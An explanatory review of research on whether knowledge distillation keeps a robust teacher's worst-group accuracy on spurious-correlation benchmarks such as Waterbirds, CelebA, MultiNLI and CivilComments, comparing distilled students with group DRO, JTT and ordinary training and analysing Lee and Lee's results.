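# Does knowledge distillation preserve a teacher's worst-group robustness to spurious correlations?

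## What are spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and knowledge distillation?

Knowledge distillation is a method for training a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large network, the teacher, which is trained first. The student takes less compute to run than the teacher, and it is usually more accurate than the same small network trained on the labels alone.

The usual measure of a network's performance is average accuracy, the share of test examples that the network gets right. Average accuracy can be high even when the network consistently fails on one particular kind of example. Such failures are common when the training data contain a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. Several training methods make a large network resistant to such links, but a robust teacher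 can still produce a student that is not robust.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Much of the research uses an artificial image dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. A network can therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone, but it will then misclassify waterbirds that appear in front of a forest.

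A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. The Waterbirds dataset has two labels and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. The smallest is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are called conflicting examples because their background points to the wrong label.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. The group gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, in percentage points. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and measured accuracies of 99.3% on landbirds on land, 96.3% on waterbirds on water, 73.3% on landbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. The model's worst-group accuracy is therefore 72.6%. The paper reports an average accuracy of 97.3%, so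 the group gap is 24.7 points.

A model can have a small gap between its average and worst-group accuracy simply because it does badly on every group. In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (Lee and Lee, 2023), a small network trained specifically for its worst group reached 47.5% on that group and 50.7% on average, on a text task with three possible answers. The gap is only 3.2 points, but both accuracies are low. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the more important measure, and the gap is useful only alongside it.

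### The other three datasets

Three more datasets recur in the distillation studies.

CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to classify whether the person's hair is blond. The spurious feature is gender, since about 98% of the men in the training set are not blond. Blond men are the rarest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%).

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nothing" occur mostly in the contradictions, an unintended result of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. The smallest group, pairs whose second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs (0.7%).

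CivilComments is a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. The rarest group is toxic comments that mention no identity, which make up 4.4% of the training set according to *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023).

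The rarest group does not always have the lowest accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests on MultiNLI, an ordinarily trained BERT, a standard text network, got 80.4% on the rarest group but 67.9% on neutral sentences with a negation. Conflicting examples are not always rare either, since non-toxic comments that mention an identity make up 35% of the CivilComments training set. Researchers group CivilComments in two ways, and worst-group scores from one grouping are not comparable with scores from the other. Lee and Lee, and Tiwari and colleagues, use four groups (toxic or not, any identity or none), whereas Liu and colleagues evaluate on 16 overlapping groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities. Of these 16 groups, ordinary training had the lowest accuracy on toxic comments that mention Christianity, at 57.4%.

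### Why "average accuracy" depends on the weighting

Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted, and the two natural weightings for Waterbirds give very different averages. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately skewed the training set, but they split each kind of bird in the test set evenly between land and water so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure accuracy reliably. The accuracies below are from Lee and Lee, for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50 that is usually used as the student.

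| Group | Training images | Share of test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 38.9% | 98.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 38.9% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 11.1% | 33.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 11.1% | 94.4% |

Weighting the network's four group accuracies by test-set share gives an average of 0.389 × (98.2 + 58.0) + 0.111 × (33.8 + 94.4), or 75.0%. Weighting the same four accuracies by training count gives about 95.1%. Worst-group accuracy is 33.8% in both cases, so the group gap is 41 points with test-set weights and 61 with training weights.

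Published papers use both conventions. Sagawa and colleagues weight by the training set, and Liu and colleagues' 97.3% is consistent with that method. Weighted by test-set shares, Liu and colleagues' four group scores would average 85.9%. Lee and Lee's 75.0% uses test-set weights, so about half of the 22-point gap between 97.3% for ResNet-50 and 75.0% for ResNet-18 comes from the difference in weighting.

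The weighting also determines how much a loss of robustness lowers average accuracy. Conflicting examples make up half of the Waterbirds test set but only 5% of the training set. Suppose a student is 20 points less accurate than its teacher on both conflicting groups and equally accurate on the others. Its average accuracy is 10 points lower than the teacher's if the groups are weighted as in the test set, but only one point lower if they are weighted as in the training set. On CelebA, whose test set has the same skew as its training set, a 20-point loss on blond men alone lowers the average by less than 0.2 points.

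Accuracy scores for rare groups are noisy because they are based on few test images. For CelebA's worst group, Sagawa and colleagues give standard deviations of 2 to 4 points, compared with 0.2 for the average. A student that scores two points below its teacher on blond men may therefore not be worse.

The group names in the table differ from those in Lee and Lee, who reverse both bird and background. They label the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds on water, and the 56 waterbirds on land as landbirds on water. Tiwari and colleagues attach the matching percentages to the same wrong names, and the error appears earlier in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, say that the 56 images are waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues put waterbirds at 23% of the training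 images, which fits 56 + 1,057 out of 4,795; under the reversed names the share would be 77%. All Waterbirds results below use the corrected names.

### Ordinary training and three ways to improve on it

**Ordinary training**, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

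Here ℓ measures how wrong the network is on example xᵢ with label yᵢ. Each group counts in proportion to its size, so waterbirds on land supply 56 of the 4,795 terms. A large network can fit those 56 images without learning enough to classify new ones well. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy on every Waterbirds group but only 60.0% test accuracy on the worst group.

**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average by a maximum over groups:

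min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of the groups with high loss and scales the update from each example by its group's weight. The catch is that a network with zero loss everywhere has already minimised the maximum as well as the average. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training tied at 41.1% on CelebA's worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large parameters, or stopped training early, so that the network could not fit everything. After tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI, while the averages fell by one to four points. Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, which is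 expensive and sometimes impossible to collect.

**JTT** (Just Train Twice) avoids most of that labelling. It first trains a network briefly in the ordinary way and collects the training examples that the network gets wrong. It then trains a fresh network on the whole training set, with each of those errors repeated λ times (100 times on Waterbirds). A network that has learned the shortcut should be wrong mostly where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a group that made up 19% of the error set but 1.2% of the training data. JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, and across four datasets it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It still needs a small validation set with group labels for choosing its settings; "no group labels" in this literature often means none in the training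 set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

**Last-layer retraining** (DFR, for deep feature reweighting) replaces only the final layer of an ordinarily trained network, a linear function that turns the network's internal features into scores for the labels. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer, in effect a logistic regression, on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large. A ResNet-50 they trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but the same network scored 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained without any conflicting examples went from 38.4% to 94% in the same test. Both networks had learned features for recognising the bird, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background, which is why they expected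 retraining that layer to work. How far this generalises is disputed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

A robust teacher is one trained or adjusted to have high worst-group accuracy. Many papers call such a teacher "debiased" instead. "Robust" here refers only to performance on known groups, not to resistance to image noise or deliberate attacks. The main teachers in Lee and Lee and in Tiwari and colleagues were trained with group DRO.

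### The distillation loss

The name "distillation" and the usual loss come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. In the form that the robustness studies use, the student minimises

loss = (1 − α) · CE(y, q) + α · τ² · KL(p^τ ‖ q^τ)

averaged over the training set. Its symbols are:

- y is the true label, and q is the student's list of probabilities for the possible labels.
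- CE is the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the student gives to the true label. This is the loss of ordinary training.
- p^τ and q^τ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after softening with the temperature τ.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when student and teacher agree exactly and grows as they move apart.
- α is the teacher weight, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 there is no teacher and the formula is ordinary training; at α = 1 the student never uses the true labels. Tiwari and colleagues write λ for the same quantity.

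Hinton and colleagues wrote the teacher term as a cross-entropy instead of a divergence. The two differ only by an amount that does not depend on the student, so both train the student in the same way.

Temperature needs a little more explanation. A classifier first computes a raw score vᵢ for each label, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 these are the network's normal probabilities, and a higher τ brings them closer together. Suppose the teacher scores "waterbird" above "landbird" by 6 on one waterbird photograph and by 3 on another. At τ = 1 the probabilities of "waterbird" are 99.8% and 95.3%, so the student gets nearly the same target for both. At τ = 4, which Lee and Lee use, they are 81.8% and 67.9%, a much clearer signal that the teacher is less confident about the second photograph. After training, the student goes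 back to τ = 1.

The factor τ² compensates for the way a higher temperature shrinks the teacher term's gradient. Without this factor, the gradient with respect to each of the student's logits is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/τ. Softening also shrinks the difference qᵢ − pᵢ roughly in proportion to 1/τ, so the whole gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/τ². At τ = 4, the gradient would be about sixteen times smaller without the correction, and α would no longer reflect the teacher term's relative influence. Hinton and colleagues showed that, at very high temperatures and with the logits centred on zero, the teacher term amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits.

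Their argument for soft targets is based on tasks with many labels. A teacher might give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and ratios like these carry information about how the teacher generalises. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments have only two labels each, so each example has just one wrong answer. The teacher therefore adds to the true label only its confidence in each example and the cases where it disagrees with the label.

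Hinton and colleagues also gave a reason for optimism about rare examples. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made 74 after it was trained to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test set, and it recognised 98.6% of them after the researchers raised its bias for the label "3", a single number in its last layer. A student can evidently learn from its teacher about cases missing from its own training data, which could help with a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land. But the digit images have no misleading backgrounds, so the result is weak evidence about data that contain a shortcut.

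Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels, which means an α closer to 1. Lee and Lee tested α values of 0.5 and 1. The choice of α affects worst-group accuracy much more than average accuracy.

Training on the loss above is called output distillation because the student learns to match the teacher's output scores or probabilities. In feature distillation, the student instead learns to match the teacher's internal activations, typically by minimising the squared distance between the two networks' features just before the last layer. When the student's layer is narrower than the teacher's, a small extra module called a projector converts one width to the other.

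### Three meanings of "preserves robustness"

A claim that distillation preserves a teacher's robustness needs a point of comparison, and the studies do not all use the same one.

Read literally, the question is how much of the teacher's worst-group accuracy the student keeps. Comparing the two accuracies mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of network size, because a smaller network might do worse on hard examples however it was trained.

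*The student against the same small network, debiased without a teacher.* This is the practical comparison for anyone deploying a small model. If applying group DRO or JTT directly to the small network works as well, distillation has added nothing to robustness. Group DRO uses group labels for the whole training set, which a distilled student may not have, and Lee and Lee say that they do not intend it as a direct competitor for that reason. A weak baseline is also easy to beat. The network mentioned above, with 47.5% worst-group accuracy, was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained with group DRO on MultiNLI. A distilled student could beat that baseline and still be 30 points below its teacher, which had 78.8%.

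Comparing the student of a robust teacher with the student of a non-robust teacher, where both students have the same size, data and loss, isolates the effect of the teacher's robustness from the effect of having any teacher at all.

The answers can differ for a single student. In Lee and Lee's Waterbirds tests, the robust ResNet-50 teacher has a worst-group accuracy of 90.8%. Without a teacher, ResNet-18 reaches 81.1% with group DRO, 80.5% with JTT and 33.8% with ordinary training. A hypothetical distilled ResNet-18 that scored 81% would be about ten points below its teacher, about level with direct debiasing, and 47 points above ordinary training. The 47-point gain would not prove that the teacher's robustness was transferred, because an ordinary teacher might also have raised the student's accuracy. Testing that would require a student distilled from an ordinary teacher, which Lee and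 Lee's main comparison does not include.

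## How much of a robust teacher's worst-group accuracy survives standard distillation?

Lee and Lee tested this directly in 2023 on all four datasets. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a student that learned only from the teacher's outputs (α = 1) had worst-group accuracy five or six points below the teacher's. When the true labels supplied half of the training loss (α = 0.5), the gap was 10 to 29 points. The drops on MultiNLI were much larger, but most of the decline also appeared in average accuracy and probably has little to do with robustness.

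### The experiment

Lee and Lee trained a ResNet-50 teacher for each image dataset and a BERT teacher for each text dataset, using group DRO with a group label on every training example. The students were pretrained ResNet-18 models for images and pretrained DistilBERT models for text. The distilled students trained on the same skewed data but without group labels, which Lee and Lee argue are typically unavailable by the time someone compresses a model.

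All distillation runs used the loss described above with τ = 4. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same small networks without a teacher, using ordinary training, JTT and group DRO. Each student's score is the mean of three runs. The paper gives no spread for the teachers' scores, so the comparisons probably used a single teacher per dataset.

The image students in the main results are slightly larger than a standard ResNet-18 because Lee and Lee added the same projector, a stack of three small convolutional layers, to each one. Some other methods in the paper need this projector between the student's features and a teacher-sized final layer, so adding it to every image student kept their sizes equal.

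The paper still appears to be a preprint. EffL's *Publications*, which the authors' laboratory maintains, mentions only the preprint and a 2023 workshop version under a different title. The first author's university page, POSTECH's *Jiwoon Lee*, also describes it as a preprint. Neither page mentions a later version with changed numbers, although the laboratory's list stops in 2023.

Each cell below gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second, in per cent.

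| Dataset | Robust teacher | Distilled student, α = 1 | Distilled student, α = 0.5 | No teacher, group DRO | No teacher, JTT | No teacher, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.9 / 90.8 | 88.6 / 84.9 | 87.9 / 67.9 | 87.0 / 81.1 | 86.7 / 80.5 | 75.0 / 33.8 |
| CelebA | 92.9 / 90.7 | 93.7 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 62.0 | 93.0 / 86.4 | 86.4 / 77.8 | 95.9 / 44.1 |
| CivilComments | 85.0 / 78.9 | 85.0 / 74.0 | 87.5 / 69.1 | 82.2 / 77.3 | 84.0 / 60.0 | 91.0 / 57.5 |
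| MultiNLI | 80.3 / 78.8 | 57.3 / 51.0 | 57.5 / 46.2 | 50.7 / 47.5 | 55.1 / 25.2 | 50.7 / 14.1 |

At α = 1, worst-group scores are fairly stable across the three runs, with a spread of 0.5 to 1.4 points (presumably a standard deviation, though the paper does not define it). At α = 0.5, the spread reaches 4.5 points on CelebA and 6.5 on CivilComments.

### General loss of accuracy and the widening group gap

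A student can have lower worst-group accuracy than its teacher because it is less accurate overall or because it is less accurate on one group. The drop in worst-group accuracy equals the drop in average accuracy plus the increase in the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. The table shows both parts for each distilled student. A negative number in the fourth column means the student's average accuracy is higher than its teacher's.

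| Dataset | α | Fall in worst-group accuracy | Fall in average | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 22.9 | 4.0 | 18.9 |
| CelebA | 1 | 6.3 | −0.8 | 7.1 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 28.7 | −2.7 | 31.4 |
| CivilComments | 1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| CivilComments | 0.5 | 9.8 | −2.5 | 12.3 |
| MultiNLI | 1 | 27.8 | 23.0 | 4.8 |
| MultiNLI | 0.5 | 32.6 | 22.8 | 9.8 |

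CelebA at α = 0.5 is the clearest example of a loss of robustness that average accuracy doesn't reveal. The smaller student network has higher average accuracy than the teacher (95.6% versus 92.9%) but much lower worst-group accuracy (62.0% versus 90.7%).

The average can rise because the robust teacher is less accurate than an ordinary model on the common groups. It classifies 93.8% of non-blond women and 93.8% of non-blond men correctly. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches 96.0% and 99.5% on the same two groups, but only 45.6% on blond men. About 85% of the people in CelebA are not blond, so a student that behaves more like an ordinary model gains on average. The distilled student's average of 95.6% is within 0.3 points of the ordinary student's. The pattern is the same on CivilComments at α = 0.5, where the student's average of 87.5% lies between the teacher's 85.0% and the ordinary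 student's 91.0%. A higher average than the robust teacher's is therefore a reason to check the student's accuracy on the rare groups.

On Waterbirds the split overstates the general loss, because the rare groups count heavily in the average. Lee and Lee do not publish per-group scores for the students in the table, but the α = 0.5 student's worst group can be inferred from its average accuracy of 87.9%. Landbirds on water make up 38.9% of the test images. If the student's worst-group accuracy of 67.9% were for this group, its average could be at most 87.5%, even if it classified every other image correctly. The worst group is therefore almost certainly waterbirds on land, which has 56 training images.

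The teacher scored about 91% on each of the two conflicting groups, so the student lost about 23 points on waterbirds on land. This rare group makes up 11.1% of the test set, so its loss lowers the average by about 2.6 points, roughly two thirds of the four-point "general" loss on Waterbirds.

### The effect of the teacher weight

Setting α to 0 turns distillation into ordinary training, so the ordinary student supplies a third point on the scale. Worst-group accuracy rises with the teacher weight on every dataset:

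| Dataset | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8% | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| CelebA | 44.1% | 62.0% | 84.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.5% | 69.1% | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | 14.1% | 46.2% | 51.0% |

Keeping the true labels at half weight lowers worst-group accuracy by 17.0 points on Waterbirds and 22.4 on CelebA, both far more than the variation between runs. The differences on CivilComments and MultiNLI are 4.9 and 4.8 points, and the CivilComments difference could be due to chance, given the 6.5-point spread at α = 0.5.

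Average accuracy gives almost no indication of this drop in robustness. On Waterbirds the two averages differ by 0.7 points. On the other three datasets the average is higher at α = 0.5, though by only 0.2 points on MultiNLI. A developer who chose the setting with the higher average would therefore pick the less robust student on three of the four datasets.

Lee and Lee conclude that distilling a robust teacher on skewed data can produce a biased student. Their results support this much more strongly at α = 0.5 than at α = 1, and they note that distillation without the true labels is often competitive. The α = 0.5 row alone therefore gives too bleak a view of standard distillation.

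The comparison covers two settings and does not isolate a cause. Multiplying a whole loss by a constant does not move its minimum, so in principle the α = 0.5 loss is equivalent to the α = 1 loss plus an equally weighted label term. In practice, halving the teacher term also halves its gradient, which makes weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) relatively stronger. Lee and Lee tuned both the learning rate and the weight decay, but they do not report which values they used at each α.

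Even if the label term is responsible, the results do not show which of its properties causes the loss. It could be that the true labels carry no information about the teacher's confidence, or that on Waterbirds 95% of them agree with the background. A run with a group-balanced label term would help separate these possibilities, but the paper does not include one. The label term also cannot explain the whole loss, because the α = 1 students never used a true label and still lost five or six points on three datasets.

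### Why the MultiNLI result says little about robustness

The largest fall in worst-group accuracy in the main results, from 78.8% to 46.2% on MultiNLI, is the hardest to interpret because average accuracy also falls, from 80.3% to 57.5%. This accounts for 22.8 of the 32.6 points lost.

Distillation did not cause this collapse, because the ordinarily trained DistilBERT had no teacher and averaged only 50.7% on a task where random guessing gets about 33%. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network and reported that it scored 82.2% on MultiNLI (the median of five runs), against 86.7% for BERT. That DistilBERT score is 31.5 points above Lee and Lee's.

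Some of that difference comes from the data. Sanh and colleagues used the development set of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. The robustness studies divide MultiNLI differently, with only about half of the sentence pairs in the training set, judging by the counts for the largest entailment group in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). The effect seems small. An ordinarily trained BERT averaged 82.8% on this division in tests by Sagawa and colleagues, about four points below the 86.7% on GLUE. A similar drop would leave DistilBERT at about 78%.

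The student's size does not sufficiently explain the result either. *Distiller* (2021), a systematic comparison of distillation methods for text, reports 72.8% on MultiNLI for a distilled BERT with 4 million parameters, compared with DistilBERT's 66 million. In Lee and Lee's experiments, DistilBERT reached average accuracies of 70.7% and 74.8% with SimKD and DeTT, two methods that copy the teacher's last layer into the student. DistilBERT also did well on the other text task, CivilComments, where training with group DRO brought its worst-group accuracy within 1.6 points of the BERT teacher's.

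The fault therefore probably lies in how the baseline students were trained or implemented on MultiNLI. Lee and Lee's BERT teacher looks normal, since its 80.3% average and 78.8% worst-group accuracy are close to the 81.4% and 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with group DRO. The published settings do not reveal the problem, and Lee and Lee do not comment on the low scores. They trained DistilBERT for ten passes over the data, twice as many as for BERT, and tried several learning rates.

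The fall from 78.8% to 46.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how much robustness a DistilBERT student loses. The 9.8-point widening of the group gap may not apply to a properly trained student either, because whatever went wrong with this student may have affected some groups more than others. The ordinary DistilBERT had a group gap of 36.6 points, compared with 16.4 for the ordinary BERT in Sagawa and colleagues' tests.

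Comparisons among the students are somewhat safer, because the same problem presumably affected all of them. The two distilled students have almost identical average accuracies, 57.5% and 57.3%, but the one with α = 1 is 4.8 points better on its worst group. Both beat the ordinary student's worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points. These results support the claims that a robust teacher's outputs help the worst group and that adding the true labels reduces the benefit, but they don't give a reliable size for either effect.

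In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) also found that distillation generally weakens a model's ability to resist spurious correlations. They tested it on natural language inference, the type of task in MultiNLI, and on image classification.

### Comparing the student with its teacher

The students keep 93% or 94% of the teacher's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments at α = 1, but 75%, 68% and 88% respectively at α = 0.5. Tiwari and colleagues, who used the same four datasets later in 2023, also interpreted earlier research as showing that a large model's resistance to spurious correlations transfers only partly.

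Some of the shortfall may come from the student's smaller size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the size of ordinarily trained networks and found that larger pretrained models consistently did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. A ResNet-18 might therefore have lower worst-group accuracy than a ResNet-50 with or without distillation.

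Lee and Lee trained both the large and the small networks with group DRO, which gives a rough idea of how much size matters. On Waterbirds, the small network trained with group DRO was 9.7 points below the large one. The distilled student was only 5.9 points below, so its size could account for the whole loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, the small networks trained with group DRO were 4.3 and 1.6 points below the large ones, while the distilled students were 6.3 and 4.9 points below. A network of the student's size can evidently do better on CivilComments than the distilled student did, and the same may be true on CelebA.

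### Comparing the student with a small network debiased directly

The next table shows the distilled student's worst-group accuracy minus that of the same small network trained without a teacher. The first number in each cell is for α = 1 and the second is for α = 0.5.

| Dataset | Against group DRO | Against JTT | Against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +3.8 / −13.2 | +4.4 / −12.6 | +51.1 / +34.1 |
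| CelebA | −2.0 / −24.4 | +6.6 / −15.8 | +40.3 / +17.9 |
| CivilComments | −3.3 / −8.2 | +14.0 / +9.1 | +16.5 / +11.6 |
| MultiNLI | +3.5 / −1.3 | +25.8 / +21.0 | +36.9 / +32.1 |

Every distilled student has much higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training gives. The choice is less clear for a developer with group labels, who could instead train the small network directly with group DRO. Distillation at α = 1 is better than group DRO on Waterbirds, worse on CivilComments and about the same on CelebA. The two-point difference on CelebA is too small to interpret with three runs and few test images of blond men. At α = 0.5, distillation is worse than group DRO on all four datasets, though by only 1.3 points on MultiNLI.

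Cheng and colleagues also report that adding a teacher's knowledge does not help when training a debiased model. The CelebA and CivilComments results fit that finding better than the Waterbirds result does.

Without group labels for the training set, the natural alternative is JTT, and distillation at α = 1 beats it on every dataset. The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because its teacher was trained with a full set of group labels, which JTT did not have. The MultiNLI margin of 25.8 points is also suspect for the reasons above.

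An appendix repeats most of the image experiments with a standard ResNet-18, without the added projector. This hardly changes the distilled students' worst-group accuracy, which at α = 1 goes from 84.9% to 84.7% on Waterbirds and from 84.4% to 84.7% on CelebA. Group DRO falls from 81.1% to 80.0% on Waterbirds and rises from 86.4% to 87.6% on CelebA, so it remains below distillation on Waterbirds and above it on CelebA. JTT improves slightly on both datasets, to 81.8% and 78.3%, but remains below distillation.

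Removing the projector affects ordinary training much more than distillation. On Waterbirds, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy drops from 33.8% to 18.6%, although its average accuracy drops only from 75.0% to 71.5%. Distillation's worst-group accuracy stays essentially the same, so its apparent gain over ordinary training rises from 51 points to 66. Lee and Lee attribute the differences to the projector's initialization, since the rest of the network begins with pretrained weights. The appendix has no results for α = 0.5.

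### Comparing the students of different teachers

Lee and Lee did not distil a student from an ordinary teacher, but another appendix partly makes up for this by replacing the group DRO teachers with teachers trained by JTT, for the image datasets only and at α = 1. The cells again give average and worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| JTT teacher | 92.0 / 86.0 | 94.7 / 77.2 |
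| Distilled student, α = 1 | 85.4 / 73.6 | 94.5 / 76.7 |
| Small network with JTT, no teacher | 86.7 / 80.5 | 86.4 / 77.8 |

On Waterbirds, the student loses 12.4 points of worst-group accuracy, about twice the loss with the group DRO teacher. It also ends up 6.9 points below the small network trained directly with JTT, which is the simpler option. On CelebA, the student loses only half a point, but its teacher was much less robust. The student's worst-group accuracy is about level with that of direct JTT, and its average accuracy is much higher, at 94.5% against 86.4%.

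The two Waterbirds teachers have almost equal average accuracy, at 91.9% for group DRO and 92.0% for JTT. Their students have the same size, training data and form of loss, but reach worst-group accuracies of 84.9% and 73.6% respectively. The difference must come largely from something in the teachers that average accuracy does not measure, probably their robustness. The CelebA results support this explanation, since the teacher with the higher worst-group accuracy again produces the student with the higher one.

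A student's worst-group accuracy probably depends on more than its teacher's, however. The two Waterbirds teachers differ by 4.8 points in worst-group test accuracy, while their students differ by 11.3. Lee and Lee note that the JTT teacher classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, and they suspect that overfitting in its features made it a poor model to copy. They based this on a student that matched the teacher's features, so it may not explain the loss in a student that matched only the outputs. Both teachers had also received some debiasing, so the comparison doesn't show how much an ordinary teacher would have helped or harmed the same student.

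## Do ordinary teachers and other kinds of compression also cost rare groups the most?

Compressing an ordinary network often leaves its average accuracy almost unchanged but lowers its accuracy on the kinds of cases where it was already low. Researchers have measured this for distillation and for pruning, which removes some of a network's parameters. There is much less evidence for quantization, which stores the parameters at lower numerical precision. Losses like those Lee and Lee found therefore occur with ordinary teachers too. However, the rarest group does not always lose the most, and in some experiments students trained with an ordinary teacher did better on hard cases than students trained on the labels alone.

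### Rare classes, demographic groups and spurious-feature groups

A rare class is a label with few training examples. The network may fail on it simply because it has too little to learn from, even if nothing in those examples points to the wrong label. A demographic group is a set of people who share an attribute such as sex or age, which may have nothing to do with the label. Spurious-feature groups are like those in Waterbirds, where the network fails on the small groups because it relies on the background.

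These categories can overlap. Blond men in CelebA are a demographic group within an uncommon class, and they also contradict the link between gender and hair colour. But a result about one category may not apply to another. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set, so they are not a rare class. Lee and Lee's ordinary ResNet-18 gets only 33.8% of waterbirds on land right, but a study that measured accuracy by class would miss that failure, because the model's accuracy on all waterbirds is 91% when the two groups are weighted by their training counts.

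Performance can also differ between demographic groups for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) trained networks to recognise smiling faces in CelebA and compared the results for younger and older people. In their training set, 51% of the younger people and 47% of the older people are smiling. Age is therefore almost useless as a shortcut for predicting smiles, so a student with a smaller gap between the age groups has not necessarily become more resistant to spurious correlations.

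### Rare and difficult classes

The main evidence on classes comes from *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021), which compared distilled students with identical networks trained on the labels alone. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they measured average accuracy and mean accuracy on each network's ten worst classes. The table shows the change due to distillation, in percentage points, at a low teacher weight of α = 0.2.

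| Teacher | Student | Average accuracy | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

The worst classes lost accuracy even when the student was as large as its teacher, so reduced model size can't be the only cause. Rarity can't fully explain the loss either, because ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of images in each class.

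Lukasik and colleagues tested the effect of rarity separately, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. On the standard, balanced versions, distillation raised both average and worst-class accuracy. They then removed training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. On this skewed CIFAR-100, distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. On the skewed CIFAR-10, it raised worst-class accuracy from 60.3% to 64.7%. Distillation can evidently help a rare class if the network has learned that class reasonably well.

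To look for a cause, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of the skewed CIFAR-100 into ten bins by the teacher's accuracy. They calculated the teacher's margin on test images, which is its probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. The average margin was negative in five of the ten bins, which means the teacher tended to favour a wrong class, often confidently. In those bins the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. They conclude that the student inherits the teacher's confident errors and can amplify them.

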